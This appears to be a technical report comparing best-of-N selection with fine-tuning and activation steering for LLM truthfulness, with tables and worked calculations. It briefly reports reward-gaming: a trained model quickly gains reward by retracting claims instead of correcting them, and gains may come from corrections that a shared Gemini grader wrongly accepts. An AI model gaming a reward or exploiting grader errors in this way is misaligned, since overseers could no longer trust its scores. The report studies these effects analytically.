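With inserted corrections and best-of-32, the trained model has 58% fewer hallucinations than plain Gemma. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this reduction to the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows them. The remaining 13 points are false claims that the corrections resolve, minus true claims that they spoil. A resolved claim counts as removed even though the false statement stays in the answer, followed by the correction.

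Best-of-32 contributes very little to the headline reduction. With a single sample per correction, the paper's formula gives a 57% reduction for the trained model. The system around the model contributes much more. Untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own single-sample corrections inserted, achieves a reduction of about 31%, more than half of the headline figure.

Most of that 31% comes from the effect on later text, since the untrained model's corrections often fail. Corrections in its own answer apparently make Gemma more careful, but they can also confuse it. In an answer about the US court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model made a valid correction about what the government had seized, but later wrote that it did not know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this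 way.

### Four scores for the corrections

The experiments that store corrections separately allow a cleaner comparison, because the corrections cannot affect the rest of the answer. The table shows what happened to the false claims that the probes caught. The last column shows how often the model left a true claim unchanged when the probes had flagged it by mistake. All figures are averages over the paper's three random seeds, calculated for this report.

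| Model and selection | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total resolved | True claims left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one sample | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% | 37% |
| Untrained, best-of-32 | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 3% |
| Untrained, best-of-256 | 14.0% | 20.4% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, one sample | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Trained, best-of-32 | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% | 0% |

Training raises the total by 35.1 points. Best-of-32 on the untrained model raises it by 13.6 points, or 39% of the training gain, and best-of-256 raises it by 17.4 points, or 49%. No N in the tested range matches the full gain. Each doubling from 32 to 256 samples added about 1.3 points on average, and at that rate the untrained model would need millions of samples to match the trained one.

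Selection matches a much larger share of the gain when only fixes are counted: 58% with 32 samples and 80% with 256. If the fix rate kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach the trained model's 16.5% at around 2,000 samples, but it might not keep rising that fast. The shares for fixes are also less certain than those for the total. At 256 samples, they range from 63% to 109% across the three seeds, compared with 46% to 54% for the total.

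Best-of-32 adds only 3.1 points to the trained model's total, compared with 13.6 for the untrained model. The gains from selection and training therefore overlap a lot. But training still adds 24.6 points when both models use best-of-32, so it provides gains that this form of selection does not.

The rows of the table cover different claims, because each model corrects claims in its own answers. The trained model makes fewer false claims, and the probes catch 9.6 per answer instead of 10.9. If training mainly removed the errors that are easiest to correct, the remaining ones would be harder, and the table would understate how much the model's corrections improved. Having both models correct the same claims would show whether it does.

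### Retracting is easier than correcting

Most of the difference between selection and training comes from retractions, where selection matches only 28% of the training gain with 32 samples and 33% with 256. A model can quickly learn to gain points by retracting claims. After 60 of 360 training steps, the model resolved 53% of the flagged false claims, slightly more than at the end of training. It retracted 50% of the flagged claims and fixed just 2.6%, fewer than before training.

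A retraction, much like answering "I have no comment" on TruthfulQA, removes a false claim without telling the reader anything new. To encourage corrections, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. By the end of training, the model corrected four times as many claims as the untrained one. A score that adds corrections and retractions together shows little of the improvement between steps 60 and 360.

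Majority voting also limits what selection can gain. When the researchers asked untrained Gemma about more than a million false claims to collect training data, it chose to retract 13% of the time and to correct 48% of the time. Yet 69% of its retractions succeeded, compared with 15% of its corrections. If every sample had a 13% chance of being a retraction, whatever the claim, a set of 32 would almost always include one, but retracting would almost never win the vote.

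A rule that returned a retraction whenever the samples contained one could resolve far more claims, perhaps more than the trained model. This is speculative, because Gemma may retract mainly where retracting is easy, in which case the 69% would not hold for other claims. Still, the matched share of 39% describes one selection rule and is not an upper limit on what selection could do with the same samples.

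### The probe and the text judge

Prasad and colleagues repeated the selection with a different judge. They asked Gemma to rate its own corrections in writing, on a scale from 1 to 10, and kept everything else the same, including the 256 samples and the vote. With this text judge, best-of-256 resolved 21.8% of the flagged false claims, compared with 34.5% for the probe. (The paper gives the gap as nearly 15 points, while its table of results implies 12.6.)

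Selecting from the same set of answers, at 256 samples, matches 14% of the fine-tuning gain with the text judge and 49% with the probe. Someone who tried only the text judge might have concluded that selection explains hardly any of the gain. More samples would not have helped, since the score with the text judge was the same at 32 samples as at 256.

The comparison also helps separate the probe's contribution from the vote's. The vote picks the same action whichever judge then scores the responses, so the vote and the text judge together account for less than 5 points of the gain. The other 12.6 points come from using the probe instead of the text judge.

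The same weakness affects training. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used the text judge's ratings as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the trained model hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method because of the expense.

### Damage to true claims

About one in ten of the flagged claims is true, and the best response in those cases is to maintain the claim. Untrained Gemma does so 37% of the time with a single sample but only 3% of the time with best-of-32, and the trained model never does.

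For selection, the cause is the majority vote. If Gemma maintains a claim in a third of its samples, a majority vote over many samples will almost never maintain it. Selection with the text judge leaves exactly the same share of true claims alone as selection with the probe, because neither affects the vote. For training, the cause is probably the reward, since the researchers trained the model only on claims that the probes had flagged and gave no reward for maintaining a claim.

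Counting this damage changes the matched share. By the paper's formula, and without inserting corrections, the overall reduction in hallucinations relative to plain Gemma is:

| Model and selection | Overall reduction |
|---|---|
| Untrained, one sample | 6% |
| Untrained, best-of-32 | 12% |
| Untrained, best-of-256 | 15% |
| Trained, one sample | 31% |
| Trained, best-of-32 | 33% |

If the base score is the 6% that untrained Gemma achieves with one sample per correction, best-of-32 matches 24% of the training gain and best-of-256 matches 33%. These shares are lower than before partly because the trained model also writes fewer false claims, and selecting among corrections can't reproduce that improvement. If the base is plain Gemma without corrections, the shares are 40% and 47%. Both bases are defensible, so anyone reporting a matched share should describe the base model.

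The table also allows a comparison with supervised fine-tuning. In an appendix, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data used for the reward probes, including over 600,000 graded corrections and retractions. On the one seed they tested, this gave an overall reduction of 9.6% without inserted corrections. Best-of-32 on the untrained model, with the probes alone, did slightly better at 12%.

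### The missing score

The share of the headline gain that selection can match is unknown, because the paper has no best-of-32 result for untrained Gemma in the headline setup, where the system inserts corrections into the answer. In that setup, untrained Gemma scores 31% with one sample, and the trained model scores 57% with one sample and 58% with best-of-32.

If best-of-32 resolved more claims but did not otherwise change the text that follows, the reduction would be about 35%, matching 15% of the fine-tuning gain. If it also made inserted corrections affect later text as strongly as the trained model's do, the reduction would be about 45%, matching 55% of the gain. The higher end of this rough range is plausible because the vote nearly eliminates decisions to maintain a claim, and the system inserts text only when the model corrects or retracts something.

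The matched share is also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro both produced the labels for all the probes and graded the final results, with largely the same prompts. Some of each gain could therefore come from corrections that Gemini wrongly accepts. These errors could distort the matched share in either direction. Training had far more opportunity to exploit them than a choice among 32 samples did, but best-of-N picks the samples with the most extreme scores.

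The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but they do not say how often they agreed with Gemini. Grading a few hundred corrections from each of the four setups with a different judge would show whether the matched share depends on the judge.

### Voting before and after training

Two other recent studies of training for truthfulness include baselines that involve selection, but neither compares its final model with judge-based best-of-N in its main results. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. Before this training, they tested how well majority voting worked with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

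The untrained model gave fewer false answers as the number of samples grew, while both correct answers and abstentions increased. Voting can increase abstention if "I don't know" is the most common reply. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong names, each 10% of the time. A single sample is then false 60% of the time, but a vote over many samples nearly always returns "I don't know". If the model instead gave the same wrong name 60% of the time, the vote would nearly always return that name.

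Wei and colleagues also applied voting to versions of the model they had trained only for accuracy, through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. These models almost never abstained, and when voting over many samples, they could give more false answers than the untrained model did with the same number. Comparing one answer per question would not have shown this, because much of the untrained model's potential to abstain appears only after voting.

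Training with TruthRL cut Llama's false answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% when the model had retrieved documents. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions from about 8% to 24%, so two-thirds of the fall in false answers came from abstaining more. A fair best-of-N baseline for this gain would also have to let the system abstain, for example when no answer scores above a threshold.

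One baseline in the main results is a model trained on selected answers. For each training question, the researchers sampled several chains of reasoning and kept one that led to the correct answer. If the model had failed to answer a question correctly in 256 attempts, they kept one that ended in "I don't know". The table gives the average truthfulness score over four datasets. In this study, the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones.

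| Model | Untrained | Trained on selected answers | TruthRL | Share of TruthRL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −38.7 | −24.6 | 5.7 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.9 | −25.1 | 10.5 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents | −7.9 | 11.0 | 23.1 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | −16.4 | −15.8 | 25.6 | 1% |

The last column is this report's own calculation. It is not a matched share, because the models answer without selection at test time. The results also vary too much between the two models to stand in for a best-of-N test. The selection used reference answers, so it was close to perfect. This suggests that the low figures for Llama reflect how little it learned from the selected answers. Imitating selected answers often loses much of the benefit of selection, as explained in an earlier section.

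### Eight long answers to choose from

The second study shows the same loss more clearly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if an answer contradicts none of the documents retrieved to check it and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they sampled eight answers to each training prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest VeriScore, which measures the percentage of claims that the documents support.

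The table shows the percentage of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers, averaged over two datasets.

| Training | False claims |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight answers | 60.9% |
| Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the binary reward | 37.5% |

Fine-tuning on the best of eight answers gained 1 point, about 4% of the gain from the binary reward. Reinforcement learning on VeriScore is the fairer comparison because it used the same kind of score, and fine-tuning achieved 5% of its gain. Chen, Asai and colleagues point out that the selected answers still contained false claims and were collected only once, before training, so the data stayed fixed as the model changed.

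Best-of-8 could still have gained more than 1 point despite the low figure. To test this, one could give the eight answers to the scoring judge and count the false claims in the best one. This would take no further training, since the selection step already requires the answers and their VeriScores.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain selection can match. On the biography dataset, one of the two tested, the untrained model's answers contain 30 claims on average, and about 76% of claims are false. If each claim were independently false with that probability, the percentage of false claims would vary between answers with a standard deviation of about 8 points. With a perfect judge, the best of eight answers would then have a percentage about 11 points below average, and the best of 32 about 16 points below. Reinforcement learning with the binary reward improved on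 the untrained model by 30 points, so selection would match about 37% of that gain with eight answers and 53% with 32.

These estimates could be much too high or much too low. If a model repeats the same false date in every biography it writes of a person, the answers differ less than the calculation assumes and selection helps less. If one early mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, makes most of the later claims false, the answers differ more and selection helps more.

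Reinforcement learning also changed the answers in a way that would be hard to reproduce by selection. The number of claims per biography fell from 30 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model had learned to leave out most of what it would have got wrong. Best-of-N selects whole answers, so it could match this only if the untrained model sometimes wrote an equally short and accurate biography. The system by Prasad and colleagues avoids that limit. It chooses a correction for each claim separately, so it can combine good corrections that would almost never occur together in a single sampled answer.

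## Activation steering compared with selection

Steering changes the probabilities of a model's answers, and the steered model then answers once. Best-of-N leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, draws N answers, and uses a judge to pick one. Many steering methods learn what to change from answers labelled true or false, and the same labels could train the judge.

### Inference-Time Intervention

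Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a method that later steering papers often use as a baseline. It acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model in most of their experiments, has 1,024 of them. The method has five steps:

1. Run labelled question-answer pairs through the model and record each head's output at the last token. TruthfulQA supplied 5,918 pairs.
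2. For each head, train a linear probe to predict from that output whether the answer is true.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues chose K = 48.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. This gives a direction θ.
5. While the model writes, add ασθ to the head's output at every token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength, usually 15 or 20.

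The best single probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than guessing. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues used the probes only to choose which heads to steer. When they also took the steering direction from the probes' weights, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 36.3%. It rose to 45.1% when they used the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and to 32.3% with a random direction.

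The gains were larger on two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6% for Alpaca and from 55.6% to 88.6% for Vicuna. For all these results, Li and colleagues learned the directions from half of the questions and tested on the other half, generating one answer per question with greedy decoding.

### A push on every answer or a choice among several

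*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2-Chat on a TruthfulQA question about whether doctors recommend defibrillation for a cardiac flatline. The model wrongly answered yes without steering and correctly answered no with it.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "No", but a base model starts its answer with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. If steering raises the logit of "No" by 2 relative to "Yes", it multiplies the odds of "No" by e², or about 7.4, so a single steered answer would be right 65% of the time. Best-of-4 sampling from the unsteered model with a perfect judge would be right 59% of the time.

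The two methods differ more on a question where "Yes" is right. If steering has the same effect there, the chance of a correct answer falls from 80% to 35%, while best-of-4 with a perfect judge raises it to over 99%. Inference-Time Intervention adds the same vector for every question. Since correct answers on TruthfulQA often start with "No", the direction it learns could partly be a push towards denial. A judge trained on the same answers could also learn to favour denials.

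Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to adapt the steering to each question. Their method steers less when a probe already rates the activations as truthful. It also sorts the training questions into three clusters and learns separate steering directions for each. On LLaMA-7B, 29.3% of answers were truthful with a single direction and 31.3% when its strength was adjusted. Separate directions raised the share to 54.0%, and the full method reached 58.0%.

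Steering can also move a model much further than selection does. For the LLaMA-7B result of 45.1%, Li and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.27 per token, presumably in nats. If the divergence is similar while the model answers questions, it adds up to about 4 nats over a 15-token answer, which best-of-N would need roughly 150 samples to match. The comparison is rough because they measured the divergence on web text, but it suggests that steering can produce answers, true or false, that a few samples from the base model would almost never include.

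### Scores before and after steering

Recent papers report gains of very different sizes. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the additive push but chooses the heads with a small neural network for each head instead of a linear probe. The last row is the Activation Addition result from the first section.

| Method and model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Scoring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
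| Inference-Time Intervention, LLaMA-7B (Li and colleagues) | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | GPT-judge |
| Inference-Time Intervention, Alpaca (Li and colleagues) | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | GPT-judge |
| Adaptive Activation Steering, LLaMA-7B (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 24.0% → 58.0% | 23.1% → 42.3% | Fine-tuned davinci-002 |
| Adaptive Activation Steering, Llama 2-Chat 7B (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | 61.8% → 73.3% | 48.6% → 65.5% | Fine-tuned davinci-002 |
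| REAL, Llama 2-Chat 7B (Zhan and colleagues) | 33.3% → 77.6% | 1.8% → 21.4% | Prompted GPT-5 mini |
| REAL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Zhan and colleagues) | 76.1% → 80.6% | 17.2% → 32.1% | Prompted GPT-5 mini |
| Activation Addition, Gemma-2-2B (Skifstad and colleagues) | 50.6% → 67.9% | 49% → 59% (own calculation) | AllenAI's Llama 2 judges |

The rows are not comparable with each other. Llama 2-Chat 7B appears twice, and before any steering it is truthful 61.8% of the time in one paper and 33.3% in the other. The judge that Zhan and colleagues prompted also counts a correct but bare "No, that's false" as uninformative, which helps to explain the score of 1.8%.

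Some of the gain in truthfulness comes from giving less informative answers. Judging by the reported products of truthfulness and informativeness, Adaptive Activation Steering lowered LLaMA-7B's informativeness from about 96% to 73%. Best-of-N can have the same effect when the judge scores only truthfulness.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also had ten experts grade answers. The experts' grades showed a gain of 24.5 points for LLaMA-7B, compared with 34 under the automatic judge, and 14 points for Llama 2-Chat, compared with 11.5. If best-of-N gained 15 points on LLaMA-7B by both measures, that would be 44% of the steering gain under the automatic judge and 61% under the experts' grades.

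The baselines in these papers include other steering methods, random directions, fine-tuning and prompting. Li, Wang, Zhan and their colleagues do not report best-of-N sampling from the unsteered model in their main results.

### Why steering papers should include best-of-N

Best-of-N is a useful baseline for a steering method that learns from labelled answers, because the same labels could also train a judge to select among samples. If best-of-N with that judge does as well as steering, the labels contain useful information, but steering has no special advantage in using it. If steering does better, the difference is what it adds over selection.

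Comparisons with prompting show why steering should be judged against other uses of the same labels. Li and colleagues used about 40 TruthfulQA questions to fit steering, and separately put examples from the same number of questions into the prompt. LLaMA-7B was truthful on 49.1% of questions with steering and 49.5% with prompting. When truthfulness was multiplied by informativeness, steering scored 43.5% and prompting 49.5%. Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with their stronger method. Steering scored higher than prompting on truthfulness, 52.0% to 43.2%, but the products were almost equal, at 39.1% and 39.5%. In both papers, combining prompting with steering gave the best results, so steering did add something, though much less than the comparison with the unprompted model suggests.

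Some methods use too few labels to train a judge. The Anthropic honesty study, for example, built its steering vector from a single pair of replies. The vector itself can still be used to score answers, with higher scores for answers whose activations point further along it. This requires no more labels than steering does.

Several steering methods already calculate a score that could be used to rank finished answers instead. Adaptive Activation Steering uses a probe's output to set how strongly to steer. REAL ranks attention heads by an estimate of how much more likely a head's activation is after a true answer than after a false one. Skifstad and colleagues measure how strongly the activation at each layer points in the wanted direction, then calculate a correction that accounts for how the change will spread through later layers.

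It is less certain whether the probes would rank answers well. Li and colleagues' best probe reached 83.3% accuracy on a random split of question-answer pairs, so answers to the same question could appear in both training and validation. The probe was also tested on the benchmark's reference answers, which may be easier to tell apart than a model's own answers.

Even if the probe's accuracy holds, the gain from selection depends on coverage. Suppose the probe accepts 83.3% of true answers and 16.7% of false ones, and on average 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's sampled answers are truthful. The table compares best-of-4 with the steered score of 45.1%.

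| Chance of a truthful answer | Best-of-4 | Share of the steering gain matched |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6% on every question | 61% | 214% |
| 63.2% on half the questions, never on the rest | 44% | 91% |
| 94.8% on a third of the questions, never on the rest | 33% | 10% |

Selection could therefore beat steering easily or barely improve on a single answer. The published scores are compatible with all three cases. Sampling each question repeatedly would show which case is closest to the model's actual behavior.

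Subtracting the best-of-N gain from the steering gain needs the same care as with fine-tuning, so the comparison should also include pass@N and a best-of-N score for the steered model.

Steering has been compared with a strongly assisted baseline before. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to steer models away from toxic text. As a baseline, they trained models by reinforcement learning, using the classifier that scored the test to provide the reward. Steering matched or beat this baseline on two of the models. Best-of-N could use the same classifier without any training, by generating several continuations and returning the least toxic one. The result would be an upper bound for best-of-N, since the same classifier would both select and score the continuations.

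### Steering is cheaper per answer

Steering takes less compute per answer than best-of-N. Best-of-4, for example, has to generate four answers and score them. Inference-Time Intervention adds a constant vector in each layer, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms and add almost no computation per answer. Adaptive Activation Steering has to run its probes as the model generates text, but it increased the time LLaMA-7B took to complete TruthfulQA by only 2%, from 18.16 to 18.53 minutes.

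This is a good reason to use steering in a product, even if selection produces equally truthful answers. The baseline is still needed because many papers also claim that steering brings out knowledge that is in the model but missing from its answers. Li and colleagues motivate their method with the gap between what a probe can detect in the model and what appears in its output. If a few ordinary samples often contain the true answer, the model was already producing it some of the time, and steering made it do so more consistently.

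The computation saved per answer also has to make up for the training needed beforehand. Zhan and colleagues report about 50 seconds of training per head. Training all 1,024 heads of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model one after another would take about 14 hours, though training them in parallel is faster.

### Multiple-choice scores leave nothing to select

Many steering papers use the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In MC1, the model scores a point if it gives the one correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to all the true options together. In both cases the model only assigns probabilities to text from the benchmark and writes no answers of its own, so there are no samples for best-of-N to choose from.

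*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports MC1 gains of roughly 5% for Gemma 2 2B and almost 8% for Llama 3 8B. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) labels two options A and B and compares the model's scores for the two letters, which avoids the errors a language-model judge can make when scoring free text.

The closest equivalent to selection would be to let a probe pick one of the answer options. This would show how well the labels separate true answers from false ones. But because the options always include a true answer, a good result would not mean that the model could have written that answer itself.

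Multiple-choice gains are also a poor predictor of gains in free-form answers. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B using 5% of the questions, the share of free-form answers that were truthful rose by 17.5 points, but multiple-choice accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

The choice of baseline can also make these gains look larger. Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improved the MC1 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 81.5% relative to Inference-Time Intervention, but Inference-Time Intervention had lowered that score from 40.2% to 24.5%. Compared with no steering, REAL raised it by 4.2 percentage points.

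### Steering at several strengths and picking an answer

Some methods combine steering with selection. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that different questions need different steering strengths. Their system, LITO, applies Inference-Time Intervention at five strengths and collects an answer at each. A trained classifier uses the model's activations for all five answers to predict which are correct. Of the answers predicted to be correct, LITO returns the one in which the model has the most confidence. If no answer is predicted to be correct, it outputs "I have no comment".

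The paper's main score is the square root of the product of truthfulness and accuracy. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and truthfulness also counts answers of "I have no comment". The table shows this score for Llama 2-Chat 7B on TruthfulQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.2 | 45.1 |
| Best single strength for the whole dataset | 31.7 | 49.9 |
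| Most common of the five answers | 31.7 | 48.1 |
| Most confident of the five answers | 31.3 | 49.4 |
| Most confident answer, or "no comment" if confidence is low | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| LITO | 38.8 | 49.6 |

For the second row, which the paper labels "best of 5", an oracle picks one strength for the whole dataset and the model answers each question once at that strength, so the result is not best-of-N sampling.

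On Natural Questions, the best fixed steering strength adds 2.5 points over no steering, and LITO adds 9.6. Most of LITO's gain therefore comes from choosing among the steered answers or declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, LITO does no better than the best fixed strength.

Declining to answer can have a large effect on this score. Suppose a system answers 30% of questions correctly and the rest falsely, so it scores 30. If it replaces false answers to 40% of all questions with "I have no comment", its score rises to about 46 with no additional correct answers.

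LITO uses five times as much computation per question as ordinary steering, so the argument that steering takes little computation doesn't apply to it. A fair baseline would draw five answers from the unsteered model, train the same kind of classifier on such answers, and have the option of declining to answer, as LITO does. The main experiments do not include this baseline, and all three simpler selection rules in the table also choose among steered answers.

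Steering at several strengths doesn't guarantee a true answer either. For the question "What flag is red and has a gold star?", none of the five strengths produced a correct one. Like best-of-N, LITO can select a correct answer only if one of its candidates is correct, though its candidates come from different distributions.

### Using one probe to steer and to select

The cleanest way to compare steering with selection is to give both the same information. An experimenter could do this with a single direction learned from one set of labels:

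1. Split the questions into training, tuning and test sets, keeping all answers to a question in the same set.
2. Learn the direction from the training questions.
3. Use the tuning questions to set the steering strength, and the temperature and N for selection.
4. On the test questions, steer the model along the direction and take one answer.
5. Draw N answers from the unsteered model and return the one whose activations score highest along the same direction.
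6. Do the same with N answers from the steered model.
7. Mark all the answers for truth and informativeness with a separate judge, and report pass@N for the unsteered model.

If selection does at least as well as steering, the labels are at least as useful for choosing answers as for changing them. If steering does better, pass@N helps show whether the unsteered model's samples included true answers that were not selected using the direction, or had no true answers to select.

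Li and colleagues got much better steering from the difference between averages than from the probe's weights, but the weights might be better for selection. Testing each direction in both roles would keep the choice of direction from favouring one method. Steering also acts on every token during generation, while the probe scores a finished answer.

Steering also changes the activations that the probe reads, so it could raise an answer's score regardless of what the answer says. To score steered answers fairly, the experimenter should run the text of those answers through the unsteered model.

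LITO comes close to this test, but its classifier receives only steered answers. Orgad and colleagues got mixed results when they used a probe to judge answers, but those results cover only selection. They also come from trivia and mathematics questions, so they do not indicate how selection would compare with steering on TruthfulQA.

Half of TruthfulQA, about 409 questions, would be enough to detect a fairly large difference between steering and selection. If the two methods disagree on 20% of those questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 4 points. With a test set of about 40 questions, which Pham and colleagues appear to have used for their random-projection method, the margin would be about 14 points.

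## Comparing methods on equal sampling and selection budgets

Best-of-N uses more compute per question than a fine-tuned or steered model that answers once. Whether it still performs better on an equal budget depends on which budget the experimenter holds equal. Worked figures without a source are this report's own calculations.

### What to hold equal

| Held equal | When it is the right choice | What it leaves out |
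|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | Measuring how much a method changes the chance of a true answer | Differences in length, and the cost of judging |
| Tokens generated | Comparing methods that write different amounts | Text the model only has to read |
| Judge calls | The judge is slow or expensive, such as a person or a model with web search | The cost of writing the candidates |
| Waiting time | A user is waiting for the answer | Work that runs in parallel |
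| Truth labels | Testing which method makes better use of the same data | All computing costs |
| Total cost, including training | Deciding what to deploy | Nothing, but it depends on prices and on the number of questions |

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compare three of these measures: model calls, tokens and price. They give the price of a call as α₁n_I + α₂n_O, where n_I and n_O are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and α₁ and α₂ are the respective prices per token. If N answers share one prompt, the provider charges for reading it only once. Wang, Jain and colleagues prefer total tokens as a general measure because it reflects both price and waiting time. For best-of-N, it overstates waiting time because the candidates can be generated in parallel.

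Which method wins can depend on how the budget is measured. Suppose a model is truthful 40% of the time when it answers directly, using 100 tokens, and 60% of the time when it reasons in writing first, using 1,000 tokens. With one answer each, reasoning wins by 20 points. With 1,000 generated tokens each, the model can give ten direct answers, and selecting among them with the imperfect judge from earlier sections raises accuracy to 75%, so best-of-10 wins. But if the judge's tokens also count and it writes 400 per verdict, 1,000 tokens cover only two direct answers and their verdicts. Best-of-2 reaches 57%, which is below the 60% for reasoning.

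Anthropic's comparison of pass@4 with a single answer from a fine-tuned model, described earlier, held neither answers nor tokens equal.

Access to truth labels can matter more than computation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again. Some earlier papers had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice test CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds. Each question has five options, so replacing GPT-3.5's rejected answers with up to two random guesses from the remaining options would have raised accuracy to about 88% without self-correction.

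### When training pays for itself

Training costs money once, while best-of-N costs more on every question. If training costs T, an answer costs a and a judge call costs j, training becomes cheaper after this many questions:

break-even = T / [N(a + j) − a]

Suppose training costs $4,000, generating an answer costs $0.001 and judging it costs $0.0002. Best-of-32 then costs 32 × $0.0012, or $0.0384 per question. That is $0.0374 more than one answer from the trained model, so training pays for itself after about 107,000 questions. Best-of-4 costs only $0.0038 more than one answer, so training would pay for itself after about 1.05 million questions.

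These figures assume the two systems are equally truthful, so N should be the equivalent N. If no equivalent N exists, there is no break-even point, and the choice depends on how much the extra truthfulness is worth.

T should include the cost of failed attempts. If the developer trained five versions at $4,000 each to get one good model, the break-even point against best-of-32 rises to about 535,000 questions. If best-of-N requires training a judge, that cost is added to best-of-N's total. A $1,000 judge would lower the break-even point for a single $4,000 training run from 107,000 questions to about 80,000. If the same judge also supplies the reward for fine-tuning, both methods need it and its cost cancels out.

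Each sample from a larger model costs more, so WebGPT's efficient pairings of model size and N, described earlier, had to balance the two. But at these prices, running best-of-32 on all 817 TruthfulQA questions would cost about $31, a small expense for a research paper.

### Debate and self-correction against voting

Most studies that equalise budgets are about reasoning and usually use majority voting as the baseline. They are still useful here because they show how much equalising budgets can change a conclusion.

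*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they settle on one. It reported gains in reasoning and factual accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the method with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test of school mathematics and compared it with voting over independent answers.

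| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

In the retest, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate among three debaters beat a vote over three answers, as in the original comparison, by 0.7 points. But three debaters who each revise once write six answers in total, and a vote over six answers beat debate by 2.1 points. With a second revision the total is nine, and voting led by 5.2 points. The retest covered only mathematics, so it doesn't settle the claim about factual accuracy.

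Researchers can also put unequal effort into prompts. In the original study of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, one task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. Rewriting raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues noticed that the instruction to use all the concepts was clear only in the later feedback, not in the first prompt. When they put it in the first prompt, a single response included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. A best-of-N baseline also needs a good prompt, as with the censored models described earlier.

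Wang, Jain and colleagues extended the comparison to seven strategies and allowed each up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually did best, but there were two notable exceptions:

- On HotpotQA, which asks for facts that the model has to combine, voting did no better than debate. A prompt that told the model to plan first, combined with voting, did better than ordinary voting.
- On the number puzzle Game of 24, GPT-4 did far better with Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions, even after counting the extra cost. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did worse than voting.

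Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and the GPT-4 result suggests that a better model can reverse a ranking at equal budgets.

### Factual questions with equal room to reason

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting several facts about the world. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. A single model could use the whole allowance in one attempt. In what they call an ensemble, a form of best-of-N, several workers split the allowance equally and answered independently, and a judge picked the best answer.

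The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One attempt | Debate | Judge picks from several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
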